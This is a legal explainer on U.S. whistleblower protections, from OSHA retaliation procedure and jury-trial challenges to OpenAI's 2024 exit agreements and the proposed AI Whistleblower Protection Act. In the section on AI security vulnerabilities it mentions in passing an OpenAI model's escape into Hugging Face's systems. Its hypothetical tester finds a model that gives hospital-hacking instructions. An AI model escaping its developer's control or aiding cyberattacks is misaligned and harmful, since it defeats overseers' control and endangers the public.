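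Miller's prediction is hard to assess from the numbers. The laws that would move account for about 30% of complaints, and a third of the staff would move with them, so each office would have about as many staff per complaint as OSHA has now. But Sarbanes-Oxley cases may need more work than the average safety complaint. A worker who reported both a dangerous robot and a false statement to investors might also have to deal with an investigator in each office.

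Government auditors have criticized the program repeatedly. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Labor Department had no reliable data on how long its cases took. The office faulted OSHA's management again in 2010, and within weeks the department's own inspector general followed with an audit of individual case files. An advocacy group that wanted OSHA to lose the program called these two reports "bookends of a devastating, top-to-bottom critique" (Common Dreams, 2010).

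The inspector general estimated that 80% of investigations under section 11(c), Sarbanes-Oxley and a trucking law had omitted at least one essential element. Weak complaints may therefore not be the only reason workers lost, since an investigator who skips an interview may never find the evidence that would make a complaint strong. The estimate is weaker evidence of the quality of investigations now.

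Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General reviewed the program again. It found that complaints had risen sharply while staffing had fallen, and that OSHA had already been struggling to finish investigations on time.

### The jury-trial challenge

Since 2024, employers have also tried to stop retaliation cases from reaching the department's administrative law judges. They rely on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the SEC cannot impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own judges. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that English and early American common-law courts heard, and an agency hearing has no jury.

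The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning in two steps. A court first decides whether the case is "legal in nature", which depends mostly on the remedy. Remedies that punish are legal, while those that restore what someone has lost have traditionally been equitable, and equity courts sat without juries. An agency can still hear a case that is legal in nature if it concerns "public rights", a poorly defined category that includes immigration, public benefits and at least some safety regulation.

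Comcast tried this argument in August 2024, after two former executives had brought a Sarbanes-Oxley case against it. In a Reuters column carried by XM, *Comcast sues US Labor Department to shut down whistleblower case*, the executives' lawyer said the company had sued because the agency's judge had ordered it to produce financial records and make two top executives available for questioning. He also argued that *Jarkesy* didn't apply because his clients, not the government, had started the case. In September 2025 a federal judge in Virginia ruled against Comcast, holding that sending the case to an administrative law judge did not violate the company's Seventh Amendment rights, according to Law360's *Comcast Corporation et al v. United States Department Of Labor et al*.

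Perdue Farms lost a similar case in North Carolina, as Law360's *Perdue Farms Inc. v. Su et al* reported in March 2026. Two chicken farmers had filed complaints under a food-safety law with a procedure like that of Sarbanes-Oxley. According to The Dissenter's *Court Rejects Perdue's Effort To Dismantle Whistleblower Review*, Judge Louise Flanagan reasoned that the farmers wanted money they would have earned without the retaliation, so the remedy restored their position and did not punish Perdue.

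That reasoning fits AIR21 and Sarbanes-Oxley well, since neither allows punitive damages. It fits some other laws less well. OSHA's order in the tugboat case included punitive damages, and the Anti-Money Laundering Act gives workers twice the pay they lost. An employer could argue that the second half of a double award is there to punish the employer and does nothing to restore the worker.

Two federal appeals court rulings could help employers. In one, decided in July 2025, the court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware ruled that the Labor Department could not use its own judges to collect back wages and penalties from Sun Valley Orchards, a farm that had employed workers on temporary visas. The court compared the case to a suit for breach of contract. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief in the case, notes that courts had historically treated back pay as an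 equitable remedy. If the Supreme Court agrees that back pay is a legal remedy, the main reason for Perdue's defeat will no longer hold.

In *Intuit v. FTC* (March 2026), the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi went further, holding that disputes over private rights belong in a federal court whether the remedy is legal or equitable. In those states, the department may therefore have to show that retaliation claims concern public rights, not only that back pay is equitable. It can reasonably argue that Congress created a new claim, since the common law let employers dismiss workers at will. Employers can answer that an unlawful dismissal resembles a broken contract or a civil wrong.

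The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in the Sun Valley case on 10 November 2026, and its docket in *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards* (2026) showed no decision by 21 November. NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026) describes the justices as divided. The department's main answer, in Sauer's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2026), is that the case falls within the public-rights doctrine. If the Court accepts this because the farm used an immigration program, the decision will have little bearing on whistleblowers. A ruling about back pay in general would matter much more to them.

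### The challenge to judges' job protection

Employers have had more success arguing that the department's administrative law judges are too hard to fire. The department can remove a judge only if the Merit Systems Protection Board finds good cause, and by statute the president can remove that board's members only for cause. Employers say these two layers of protection unlawfully limit the president's control of the executive branch.

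The government no longer disputes this. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court in the Comcast case that it considered the multiple layers of protection unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Ends Defense of In-House Judge in Comcast Whistleblower Case* (2025). It still defends the Labor Department's power to hear cases, as it did at the Supreme Court in Sun Valley.

The result now depends heavily on where the employer sues. In Texas, Judge Sim Lake relied on an appeals-court ruling in *Jarkesy* to pause a discrimination case against a federal contractor (Bloomberg Law, *ABM Wins Court Pause of Labor Department In-House Judge Case*, 2024). In December 2025 he did the same in a retaliation case, blocking the department from proceeding with a former employee's complaint against the gas company Kinder Morgan while the company's lawsuit continues (Bloomberg Law, *Labor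 Department Blocked From Adjudicating Whistleblower Case*, 2025).

Gordon's employer asked a court in Washington, D.C., for a similar order in August 2026. Judge Beryl Howell refused within two weeks, partly because the company had waited more than two years after learning of the hearing and might still win there. She was also bound by an appeals-court ruling that appearing before an improperly protected official is not, by itself, the irreparable harm needed for an injunction. She did not decide whether the judges' protection is constitutional.

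### What a successful challenge would do to a pending complaint

An order like the one in the Kinder Morgan case pauses the agency hearing but does not decide whether the employer retaliated. The worker's options then depend on the law she filed under. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she can use the 180-day route to federal court, where the employer gets the jury trial it sought. An aviation worker has no such route and must wait for the employer's lawsuit to end. Section 11(c) cases should continue as before, because the Labor Department already has to bring them in federal court.

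If OSHA has ordered the employer to take the worker back, the worker needs to check whether the wording of the injunction prevents the Labor Department from enforcing that order.

A final ruling against the judges' job protection would probably do less damage than the delay. Courts can strike down the protection and leave the judges in place, and the hearing could then resume before a judge whom the administration can dismiss more easily. A ruling that only courts can award back pay would be more serious. Workers who can move their cases to court could still seek lost wages there, but an AIR21 worker with a valid claim for lost wages might have nowhere to bring it until Congress changed the law.

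Even an unsuccessful challenge can delay a worker's case for a long time. One of the two farmers, Craig Watts, filed his complaint against Perdue in 2015. Bloomberg Law's *Perdue Denied Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Labor ALJs* (2025) reports that a court refused to halt the agency proceedings in January 2025. Perdue's lawsuit still prevented the hearing planned for that April. Watts had waited more than ten years by the time Perdue lost the lawsuit.

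## 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements and the limits of existing law

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that barred them from ever criticizing the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned as pay. Retaliation laws deal with punishment after someone makes a report, but these agreements discouraged people from making one.

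### What departing staff had to sign

The ban was unusually broad. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that it would have covered criticism based on publicly known facts. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would have breached it, according to the Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo reported that some people had only a week to sign or forfeit their equity.

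Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign the exit agreement. Gantt values Kokotajlo's equity at about $1.7 million, and Sayidali and colleagues at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo thought it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He expected to lose it, but OpenAI never took it. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say.

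After Vox published the story in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and wrote that he had not known about the equity provision. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents signed by Altman and other executives suggested he had known. In a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew, according to Fortune.

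OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also promised to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and release people from existing ones, except where the promise not to criticize was mutual. In a letter to five senators that summer, it repeated its pledge not to enforce these terms, again with exceptions, NDTV reported.

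The senators had also asked whether OpenAI could still punish critics by excluding them from tender offers, the organized sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI repeated in its reply that it would not cancel anyone's equity. That didn't answer the question, because someone can keep shares for years without being able to sell them.

Kokotajlo would have struggled to bring a retaliation complaint over any of this. He had resigned, the company had not yet taken anything from him, and it had made the threat because he refused to sign, not because he had reported something. His case would have been stronger if OpenAI had canceled his equity after he wrote to a regulator, but he would still have needed a law that covered both his report and a punishment imposed after he left.

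### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The group asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous reporting process, and to support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

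The letter also claims that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". Many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated.

The claim is largely right for employees of a private AI developer in California. Bullock and Arnold consider section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, the most important protection these employees had. It covers only reports of suspected violations of law. They imagine a company whose new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, releases the model and publicly misrepresents its test results. Bullock and Arnold doubt that an employee who told the government would have any remedy if the company fired her.

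The employee in that example may have a stronger case than they suggest. Section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe that the employer is breaking the law, and federal law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. An employee who reported the false test results as consumer deception would have a reasonable claim to protection, even if a regulator later disagreed. The gap in protection is widest when the company has said nothing false but its model is dangerous.

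The claim is too broad as a description of American law in general. Section 11(c) and the laws for federal employees and contractors already protected some warnings of danger even when no law had been broken. Railroad workers were protected when they reported hazardous safety or security conditions, and section 740 of New York's Labor Law protected private-sector workers who reported a substantial and specific danger to the public. A similar protection took effect in Illinois in January 2025.

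Some of these laws could have helped colleagues of the people who signed the letter. Google was already a Pentagon contractor, so its American employees could argue that the contractor law covered them, but OpenAI didn't receive its Pentagon award until a year after the letter. A tester in OpenAI's San Francisco office therefore had much less protection in June 2024 than one doing the same job in Manhattan.

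None of these laws would have given private-sector signatories everything they wanted. The contractor laws don't protect disclosures to journalists, and New York's law protects reports to a supervisor or a public body. In the letter, the signatories asked for a right to go public when other processes fail, which would need either a new law or the companies' consent.

### The complaint to the SEC

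In July 2024 the Washington Post published a letter to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers. The letter, dated 1 July, referred to a formal complaint they had already filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The lawyers' account, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations: OpenAI's non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, and staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret, and give up the money that Congress offers whistleblowers as an incentive to report.

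The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which the agency adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids any person to "take any action to impede" someone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement for that purpose.

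The SEC reads the rule broadly. SEC staff explain in *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) that an attempt to stop someone from reporting can break the rule even if the person reports anyway. A sentence allowing reports to the government may not save an agreement if another clause undercuts it. In 2023, the SEC charged the game company Activision Blizzard over separation agreements that included such a sentence but also required former staff to tell the company if an agency contacted them about a complaint.

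The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that 22 former employees had signed. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* describes this as the first such case against a private company outside the brokerage and investment-advice business. OpenAI therefore could not have defended itself by arguing that its shares were unlisted.

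The rule has two serious limits for AI workers. First, it protects only communication about securities violations, so it does not cover a warning to another agency that a model can help someone build a weapon. Second, only the SEC can enforce it. If OpenAI dismissed an employee for refusing to sign an unlawful agreement, the employee could not sue under the rule, and any fine would go to the government.

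Rule 21F-17 is an SEC rule, so she may also be able to report an agreement that breaches it. If she sends the SEC a copy in writing and the company then punishes her for it, she could bring a Dodd-Frank retaliation suit. At a listed company, an internal complaint that the agreement breaks the rule could also count as a protected report under Sarbanes-Oxley.

In August 2024, Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. No SEC case against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known, and the agency's list of enforcement actions, last updated in April 2025, does not include one. The next case under the rule appears to have come in May 2026, against the shoe retailer Foot Locker. Regulatory Oversight (2026) calls it the first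 under Paul Atkins, who became SEC chair in April 2025. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could still act on agreements signed in early 2024.

The Foot Locker case suggests what OpenAI might face. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 departing employees had signed a clause waiving their right to a whistleblower award in return for severance pay. The SEC did not know of anyone the clause had stopped from reporting, or of any attempt to enforce it. Foot Locker had started removing the clause before the SEC contacted the company. The SEC still found a violation, so OpenAI's withdrawal of its terms would not be a complete defense.

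The fine was only $148,000. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) notes that this was $1,000 per agreement and that many earlier penalties were much higher. At that rate, a company would pay $1 million for a thousand unlawful agreements, less than Kokotajlo alone had at stake.

A company could also challenge the rule itself. A commentator in the National Law Review argues that the SEC exceeded its authority, because Congress prohibited retaliation by employers and the rule restricts everyone. A federal judge in New York rejected that argument in 2021. However, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute since 2024, so another judge might rule differently.

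### Confidentiality terms and trade secrets

Most AI workers sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it usually outlasts the job. A non-disparagement term goes further because it can forbid criticism that reveals no secrets. Bullock and Arnold think a court might refuse to enforce either against a genuine whistleblower, but the prospect of being sued can keep people quiet even if they would probably win.

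A general release carries a separate risk because the worker gives up claims she already has against the company, which may include a claim for retaliation. Some laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, restrict such waivers, but they may not cancel a release that a worker signs in return for severance after losing her job, so she should get advice before signing.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, a person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, which the public can't see. If she sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any filing that contains it is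 under seal. The section covers contractors and consultants as well as employees.

Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue the worker, but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the federal trade-secret act. The whistleblowers' law firm says OpenAI's agreements may also have violated this requirement, according to Whistleblower Network News's summary of the firm's fact sheet.

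The immunity has the same gap that the "right to warn" letter criticized. Suppose the safety tester privately sends a state official her test results, including secret details of how the model's safeguards work. If she is reporting that the company lied to investors, the immunity should cover her. If she is reporting only that the model is dangerous, she has no suspected violation of law to report. The section also does not mention breach-of-contract claims, so the company might sue her over the confidentiality agreement instead.

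The immunity also doesn't permit unauthorized access to files, and a worker who takes too much may have to defend herself in court before establishing that it applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had removed documents from his office and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the employer's trade-secret claim because the court did not yet have the facts needed to establish immunity.

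### Why employers want confidentiality

AI companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A competitor or a hostile government could save years of work by stealing a model's weights or learning how the company trained it, and some of the most valuable methods are short enough to explain in a conversation. A company that lets each employee decide what to disclose may also lose trade-secret protection, because the law covers only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

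Secrecy can protect the public too. A tester who publishes proof that a model helps with cyberattacks may show attackers how to get that help before the company has fixed the fault. She may also not know that another team has already blocked the method she found, or has agreed with the government not to discuss it.

Safety work also depends on frank writing. A company needs its testers to describe the worst thing a model might do before they know whether it can. If any such message might reach a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer, people will write less or ask a lawyer to soften the wording first, and the managers who decide on a release will know less about the risks.

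Employers can point to a recent case in which federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. A company can't assume that every insider acts in good faith, and a law that excused any disclosure labeled a safety concern would protect people who steal confidential information as well as whistleblowers.

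These are strong arguments against a general right to publish. The "right to warn" letter partly accepts them, since it asks for open criticism only where companies can still protect their trade secrets. The arguments are much weaker as a defense of OpenAI's exit terms, which covered opinions and public facts. They are also weaker against confidential reports to a regulator, although an agency can leak information or suffer a break-in. A company could meet most of its security needs with a narrow confidentiality agreement that allows such reports.

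### Arbitration clauses signed at hiring

Many employment contracts include clauses that send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, which keeps the evidence out of public view and leaves the worker without a jury. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce these clauses, so a worker can usually avoid arbitration only if Congress has made an exception for her kind of claim.

| Claim | Can the clause keep her out of court? |
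|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | No |
| Anti-Money Laundering Act | No |
| Retaliation laws for consumer finance and derivatives trading | No |
| Dodd-Frank suit after a report to the SEC | Yes, according to two federal appeals courts |
| Federal contractor laws | Yes, according to the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi |
| False Claims Act | Usually |
| California's section 1102.5 | Usually |

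The contractor laws' ban on waivers does not mention arbitration, so it may not defeat an arbitration clause, even though its wording suggests it would. A worker can check whether a law expressly mentions arbitration, as Sarbanes-Oxley does.

An arbitration clause does not bind a government agency that never signed it. The Supreme Court held this in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), in which a federal agency sued over the firing of an employee who had agreed to arbitrate. The Labor Department can therefore still bring a section 11(c) case, and the labor board can still prosecute a charge. An inspector general can also investigate a contractor, even if the worker later has to take her own claim to an arbitrator.

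A worker with both a Sarbanes-Oxley and a Dodd-Frank claim may therefore have to pursue the first in court and the second in arbitration. She would then have to ask the judge to hold the jury trial first, because an arbitrator's findings on why the company dismissed her could affect what she can argue in court.

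## 2025: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the laws it borrows from

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025, a year after OpenAI's exit agreements became public. The U.S. Congress lists two more Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the bill, which went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a House companion, H.R. 3460. The bill would protect people who report a serious danger from AI even if nobody has broken a law. The "right to warn" letter had criticized the lack of such protection. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026, so nobody can file a complaint under either yet.

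Most of the bill's procedure follows the Anti-Money Laundering Act almost word for word, as a comparison with OSHA's *Anti-Money Laundering Act (AMLA)* shows. That act took its agency procedure from AIR21 and its court time limits from Dodd-Frank. Copying these rules helps because OSHA's investigators already know them, but it also carries over some poor drafting that could cause a worker to lose her claim.

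### Workers and employers

The bill protects any "covered individual", which includes current and former employees and independent contractors. It would cover a self-employed tester whom an AI company pays to attack its models, whereas under the federal contractor laws she would probably have to argue that she is protected. The ban on retaliation also extends to "post-employment" terms, so it should apply if a company cancels a former employee's vested equity because she wrote to a regulator. It would have helped Daniel Kokotajlo less, because OpenAI threatened his equity over his refusal to sign a release, not over a report.

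Under the bill, an employer is anyone engaged in commerce who pays a covered individual for work. The company doesn't have to be listed on a stock exchange, hold a federal contract or build AI itself. Fisher Phillips, in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), told its employer clients that the bill could cover every business that uses AI tools, and that they might face complaints about biased algorithms.

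The payment test could make it harder for people who work through staffing firms to claim protection. The AI developer pays the firm, and the firm pays the data labeler. If she tells the developer's safety manager about a danger and the developer ends her assignment, it may reply that it was never her employer. The bill's protection for internal reports has the same problem, because it covers only reports to people at the worker's own employer. She would be safer if she also sent the warning to her staffing firm or a regulator. Someone who tests a model for free has no employer under this definition.

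The AI Whistleblower Protection Act's definition of "employer" mentions officers and employees, but it probably doesn't cover a manager who doesn't personally pay the worker. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, a worker can bring a claim against the individual manager who dismissed her.

### Dangers, violations and stolen models

The bill would protect a worker who reported an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". The first term includes any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, which would settle some cases that are doubtful under existing law. For example, an employee who reported that her company was smuggling advanced chips to train a model would no longer need to find a link to sanctions or money laundering. A breach of state law would not count by itself, so conduct that violated only California's SB 53 would be an AI violation only if it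 also met the bill's test for danger.

Under that test, a company also commits an AI violation if it does not respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that threatens national security or the public's health or safety. The contractor laws use the same phrase for health and safety, so courts would probably ask how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

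The wording creates a problem for the first person to notice a danger. When the safety tester emailed her manager in March about the hospital-hacking instructions, the company had not yet had a chance to respond, so its lawyers could argue that she reported a danger but not a failure to deal with one. She could answer that the bill also protects reports of conduct she reasonably believes is an AI violation, and that going ahead with the release was such conduct. OSHA cites court decisions under Sarbanes-Oxley that protect a reasonable belief that conduct could lead to a violation. Still, she would do better to say in the email both that the model gives these instructions and that the release is three weeks away with nobody assigned to fix the problem.

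An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain an AI system at or beyond the state of the art. An engineer could use this clause to report that any contractor can download a model's weights without a second person's approval. She would not have to show that a theft was likely. The tester could not use it, because her method lets outsiders misuse the model but not take it. An employee who had foreseen the OpenAI model's escape into Hugging Face's systems would also have to rely mainly on the danger clause, unless the escape could have let someone else obtain the model.

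Bullock and Arnold read the security clause as covering algorithmic secrets as well as weights. The text supports that reading less clearly for secrets, since the clause protects an "artificial system", which the bill defines as software, a tool or something similar. A stolen document that explains how to train a model is not obviously any of these. The clause also excludes models that have fallen behind the state of the art, though attackers might still find them useful.

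The bill defines AI broadly, with five overlapping descriptions. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. This exclusion seems unlikely to cover a chatbot, even one with hundreds of millions of users, because the AI in a chatbot is the product itself. The exclusion also applies only to the term "artificial system", and one of the five descriptions covers machine-learning techniques without using that term.

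### Where a worker could take her concern

Outside the company, a worker could report to the appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law-enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The money-laundering law specifies federal agencies, but the bill does not, so a report to a state attorney general should count. A report to a government institute that tests models but does not regulate is less certain to qualify. The bill creates no AI regulator and does not require any agency to act on the reports it receives.

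Under the bill, the tester could report the problem to a supervisor or to anyone else at the company she reasonably believes has authority to look into it. Her own manager would therefore qualify as a recipient of her email, which might not be true under the contractor laws. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the bill would protect her even if she had not written to the SEC.

The press, the public, outside evaluators and advocacy groups are not on the list. An employee who signed an open letter about a dangerous model or sent her results to an independent testing organization would have no protection for doing so. She could still have a claim if she had also told a regulator and could show that the company punished her for that report.

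The bill protects testimony in congressional investigations and in cases brought by a government agency, but it doesn't mention private lawsuits, so an employee who gave evidence for a family suing over a chatbot might not be protected. It also doesn't protect a refusal to take part in conduct the employee objects to. If the tester declined to sign a safety approval and explained why in writing, the explanation could be a protected report, but the company could say it had dismissed her for the refusal.

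A worker must also make her report by a "lawful act", so she could lose her claim if she took documents illegally. The federal trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. The bill classes a failure to respond to danger as an "AI violation" but doesn't make that failure illegal or amend the immunity. The tester might therefore have a remedy for her dismissal and still face a trade-secret suit over the test results she sent.

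She would also have less assurance that her identity would stay secret. The money-laundering law and Dodd-Frank both restrict what the receiving agencies can disclose about a whistleblower's identity, but the bill contains no such rule.

### From complaint to jury trial

The worker would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, who would probably assign it to OSHA or to whichever office takes over OSHA's cases. The AIR21 procedure would then apply, including the contributing-factor test and the possibility of reinstatement before a hearing. If the Secretary had not issued a final decision within 180 days of the filing, the worker could sue in federal court and request a jury trial, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith. The congressional bill H.R. 3460 sets out the same agency procedure and jury right.

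Suppose the bill had been in force when the company dismissed the tester on 1 May 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | The company tells her that it is dismissing her |
| 1 July 2026 | She files her complaint |
| 30 July 2026 | Her 90 days to file would have ended |
| 30 August 2026 | OSHA's findings are due |
| 14 October 2026 | She receives a late finding that dismisses her complaint |
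| 13 November 2026 | Last day to object and request a hearing |
| 29 December 2026 | First day she can sue, if there is still no final decision |

If she ignored the October letter, the dismissal would become final in November and she would never reach the December date.

The 90-day filing deadline comes from the AIR21 procedure in the U.S. Code (2023), not from the bill's own text. Under that procedure, a person may complain "not later than 90 days after" the violation. The bill applies the procedure to complaints and sets no other deadline for them, so the 90 days appear to apply. OSHA has already read the money-laundering law this way, and that law also states no deadline. Railroad workers follow AIR21's procedure too, but they have 180 days because Congress gave them a separate deadline, as OSHA (2015) explains. A worker who read only the bill would find limits of six, three and ten years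 and could think she had years to file.

If the tester wins, she gets her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. OSHA's rules for the money-laundering law suggest how this would work. OSHA subtracts a worker's earnings from other jobs when it calculates back pay. If the tester lost $300,000 in salary but earned $100,000 elsewhere, her back pay would be $200,000 and the doubled award $400,000. OSHA adds interest that compounds daily and allows damages for distress. The bill leaves open whether unvested shares count as back pay.

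A preliminary order to reinstate a worker might be hard to enforce. AIR21's enforcement clause refers to final orders, and a different paragraph of the statute covers preliminary ones. OSHA maintains that courts can enforce both, but acknowledges a contrary appeals court decision from 2006.

Going to court can also end the reinstatement order. Two computational scientists lost their jobs at ExxonMobil after they had raised concerns, Judge Phipps wrote, that the company was overstating its earnings. In October 2022, OSHA ordered the company to take them back, and it refused. According to Proskauer's *Third Circuit Refuses to Enforce Preliminary Reinstatement Order Issued by OSHA*, the appeals court ruled in 2024 that they could no longer seek enforcement because they had left the agency process to sue over their dismissals. A worker under the bill would face the same choice because reinstatement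 orders would come from the same procedure.

She would also need to sue before the department's decision became final. Read literally, the bill lets her sue whenever the department has not decided within 180 days, even if it later rejects her claim. But the Labor Department reads the same words in the money-laundering law to mean that once its decision is final, the worker can only appeal. An Administrative Review Board decision normally becomes final 28 days after it is issued. OSHA's rules treat the case as pending until then, and specify where a worker who sues during that period should send a copy of her lawsuit. She might therefore lose before the board and still start again with a jury, although an employer would certainly object.

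### What the longer limits do after a missed deadline

The six-, three- and ten-year limits apply only to the lawsuit. A worker can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and the bill requires that complaint to follow AIR21's rules. If the tester first learned of the bill in September 2026, four months after her dismissal, she would probably have no claim, even though the shortest time limit for suing would not expire until May 2029.

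Cases under Sarbanes-Oxley show that a worker who files late can expect little sympathy from the courts. Erin Daly lost her job at Citigroup in 2014 and complained to OSHA about two years later, though the deadline was 180 days. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that a court had no power to hear her Sarbanes-Oxley claim, according to FindLaw's *Daly v. Citigroup Inc*. It ruled this way partly because Congress had put the requirement to complain to the agency first and the court's jurisdiction in the same sentence, as the AI whistleblower bill also does.

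In *Jaludi v. Citigroup* (2023), the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware disagreed about the court's power but still ruled against the worker. "Procedural errors can sink a case", Judge Bibas wrote, even when they don't remove a court's power to hear it. Under that approach, a judge could at least consider an excuse for filing late, and a company could lose the objection by failing to raise it.

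Courts rarely excuse late complaints. Proskauer's *7th Circuit Affirms Denial of Equitable Tolling of Statute of Limitations* describes a man who complained to OSHA 350 days after his dismissal. The court rejected his argument that forms he had sent to the SEC were retaliation complaints filed with the wrong agency. In another case, General Electric told a project manager in April 2019 that it would lay him off in June. The Second Circuit agreed that his complaint was too late and found no reason to extend the deadline.

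The longer limits do help a worker who filed a complaint on time but waited to sue. National Law Review's *Fourth Circuit Applies Four-Year Statute of Limitations* describes a Sarbanes-Oxley plaintiff who told OSHA that she wanted to end its process, then sued almost two years later, nearly three years after her dismissal. Sarbanes-Oxley sets no time limit for the lawsuit, so the court applied a general four-year limit and let her continue. Under the bill, she would have been close to the three-year limit.

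The time limits can also hurt a worker who waits for the agency, because the bill doesn't pause them while a complaint is pending. The tugboat captain Robert Gordon was still waiting for a hearing more than four years after he lost his job. A worker who waited that long under the bill could lose her right to sue before she got a hearing, depending on the meaning of the word "or" in the bill's time limits.

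### Whether the earlier or the later limit governs

The bill bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the important facts. It also bars any lawsuit more than ten years after the retaliation. Someone who learns of her dismissal on the day it happens has three years to sue if the earlier limit governs, or six if the later one does.

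Under ordinary grammar, the earlier limit appears to apply, so a worker who has missed either one would be too late. In the same way, a rule that nobody may enter without a ticket or after nine o'clock keeps out a ticket-holder who arrives at ten.

The ten-year cap supports the opposite reading, that the later limit governs. Under that reading, the cap matters whenever a worker discovers the retaliation more than seven years after it happened. If workers had to meet both limits, none could sue more than six years after the retaliation, and the cap would have no purpose. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law useless.

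The table shows the last day to sue over retaliation on 1 May 2026. It assumes that the worker complained to the Labor Department within 90 days of learning about it:

| She learns of it on | If the earlier limit governs | If the later limit governs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | 1 May 2029 | 1 May 2032 |
| 1 May 2030 | 1 May 2032 | 1 May 2033 |
| 1 May 2034 | Already too late | 1 May 2036 |

The later dates are realistic for secret blacklisting, which a worker may discover only when a recruiter tells her why nobody would hire her. OSHA starts the 90-day period when the worker knows or should know of the employer's decision, so she could still complete the agency step.

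The bill contains neither "whichever occurs last" nor "the earlier of", phrases Congress has used to make this kind of clause clearer in other laws. Vorys' *Supreme Court Extends Limitations Period in Non-Intervened FCA Cases* quotes the False Claims Act, which has similar limits of six, three and ten years but adds "whichever occurs last". Those words mattered in a whistleblower's fraud suit described in SCOTUSblog's *Expanding the time for private suits under the False Claims Act*. The plaintiff, Hunt, sued after the six years had run out but within three years of telling federal agents about the fraud, and the Supreme Court let his case continue. For private securities-fraud suits, Congress instead set the deadline at "the earlier of" two dates, as Cadwalader's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Standards Governing the Statute of Limitations for Private Claims* notes.

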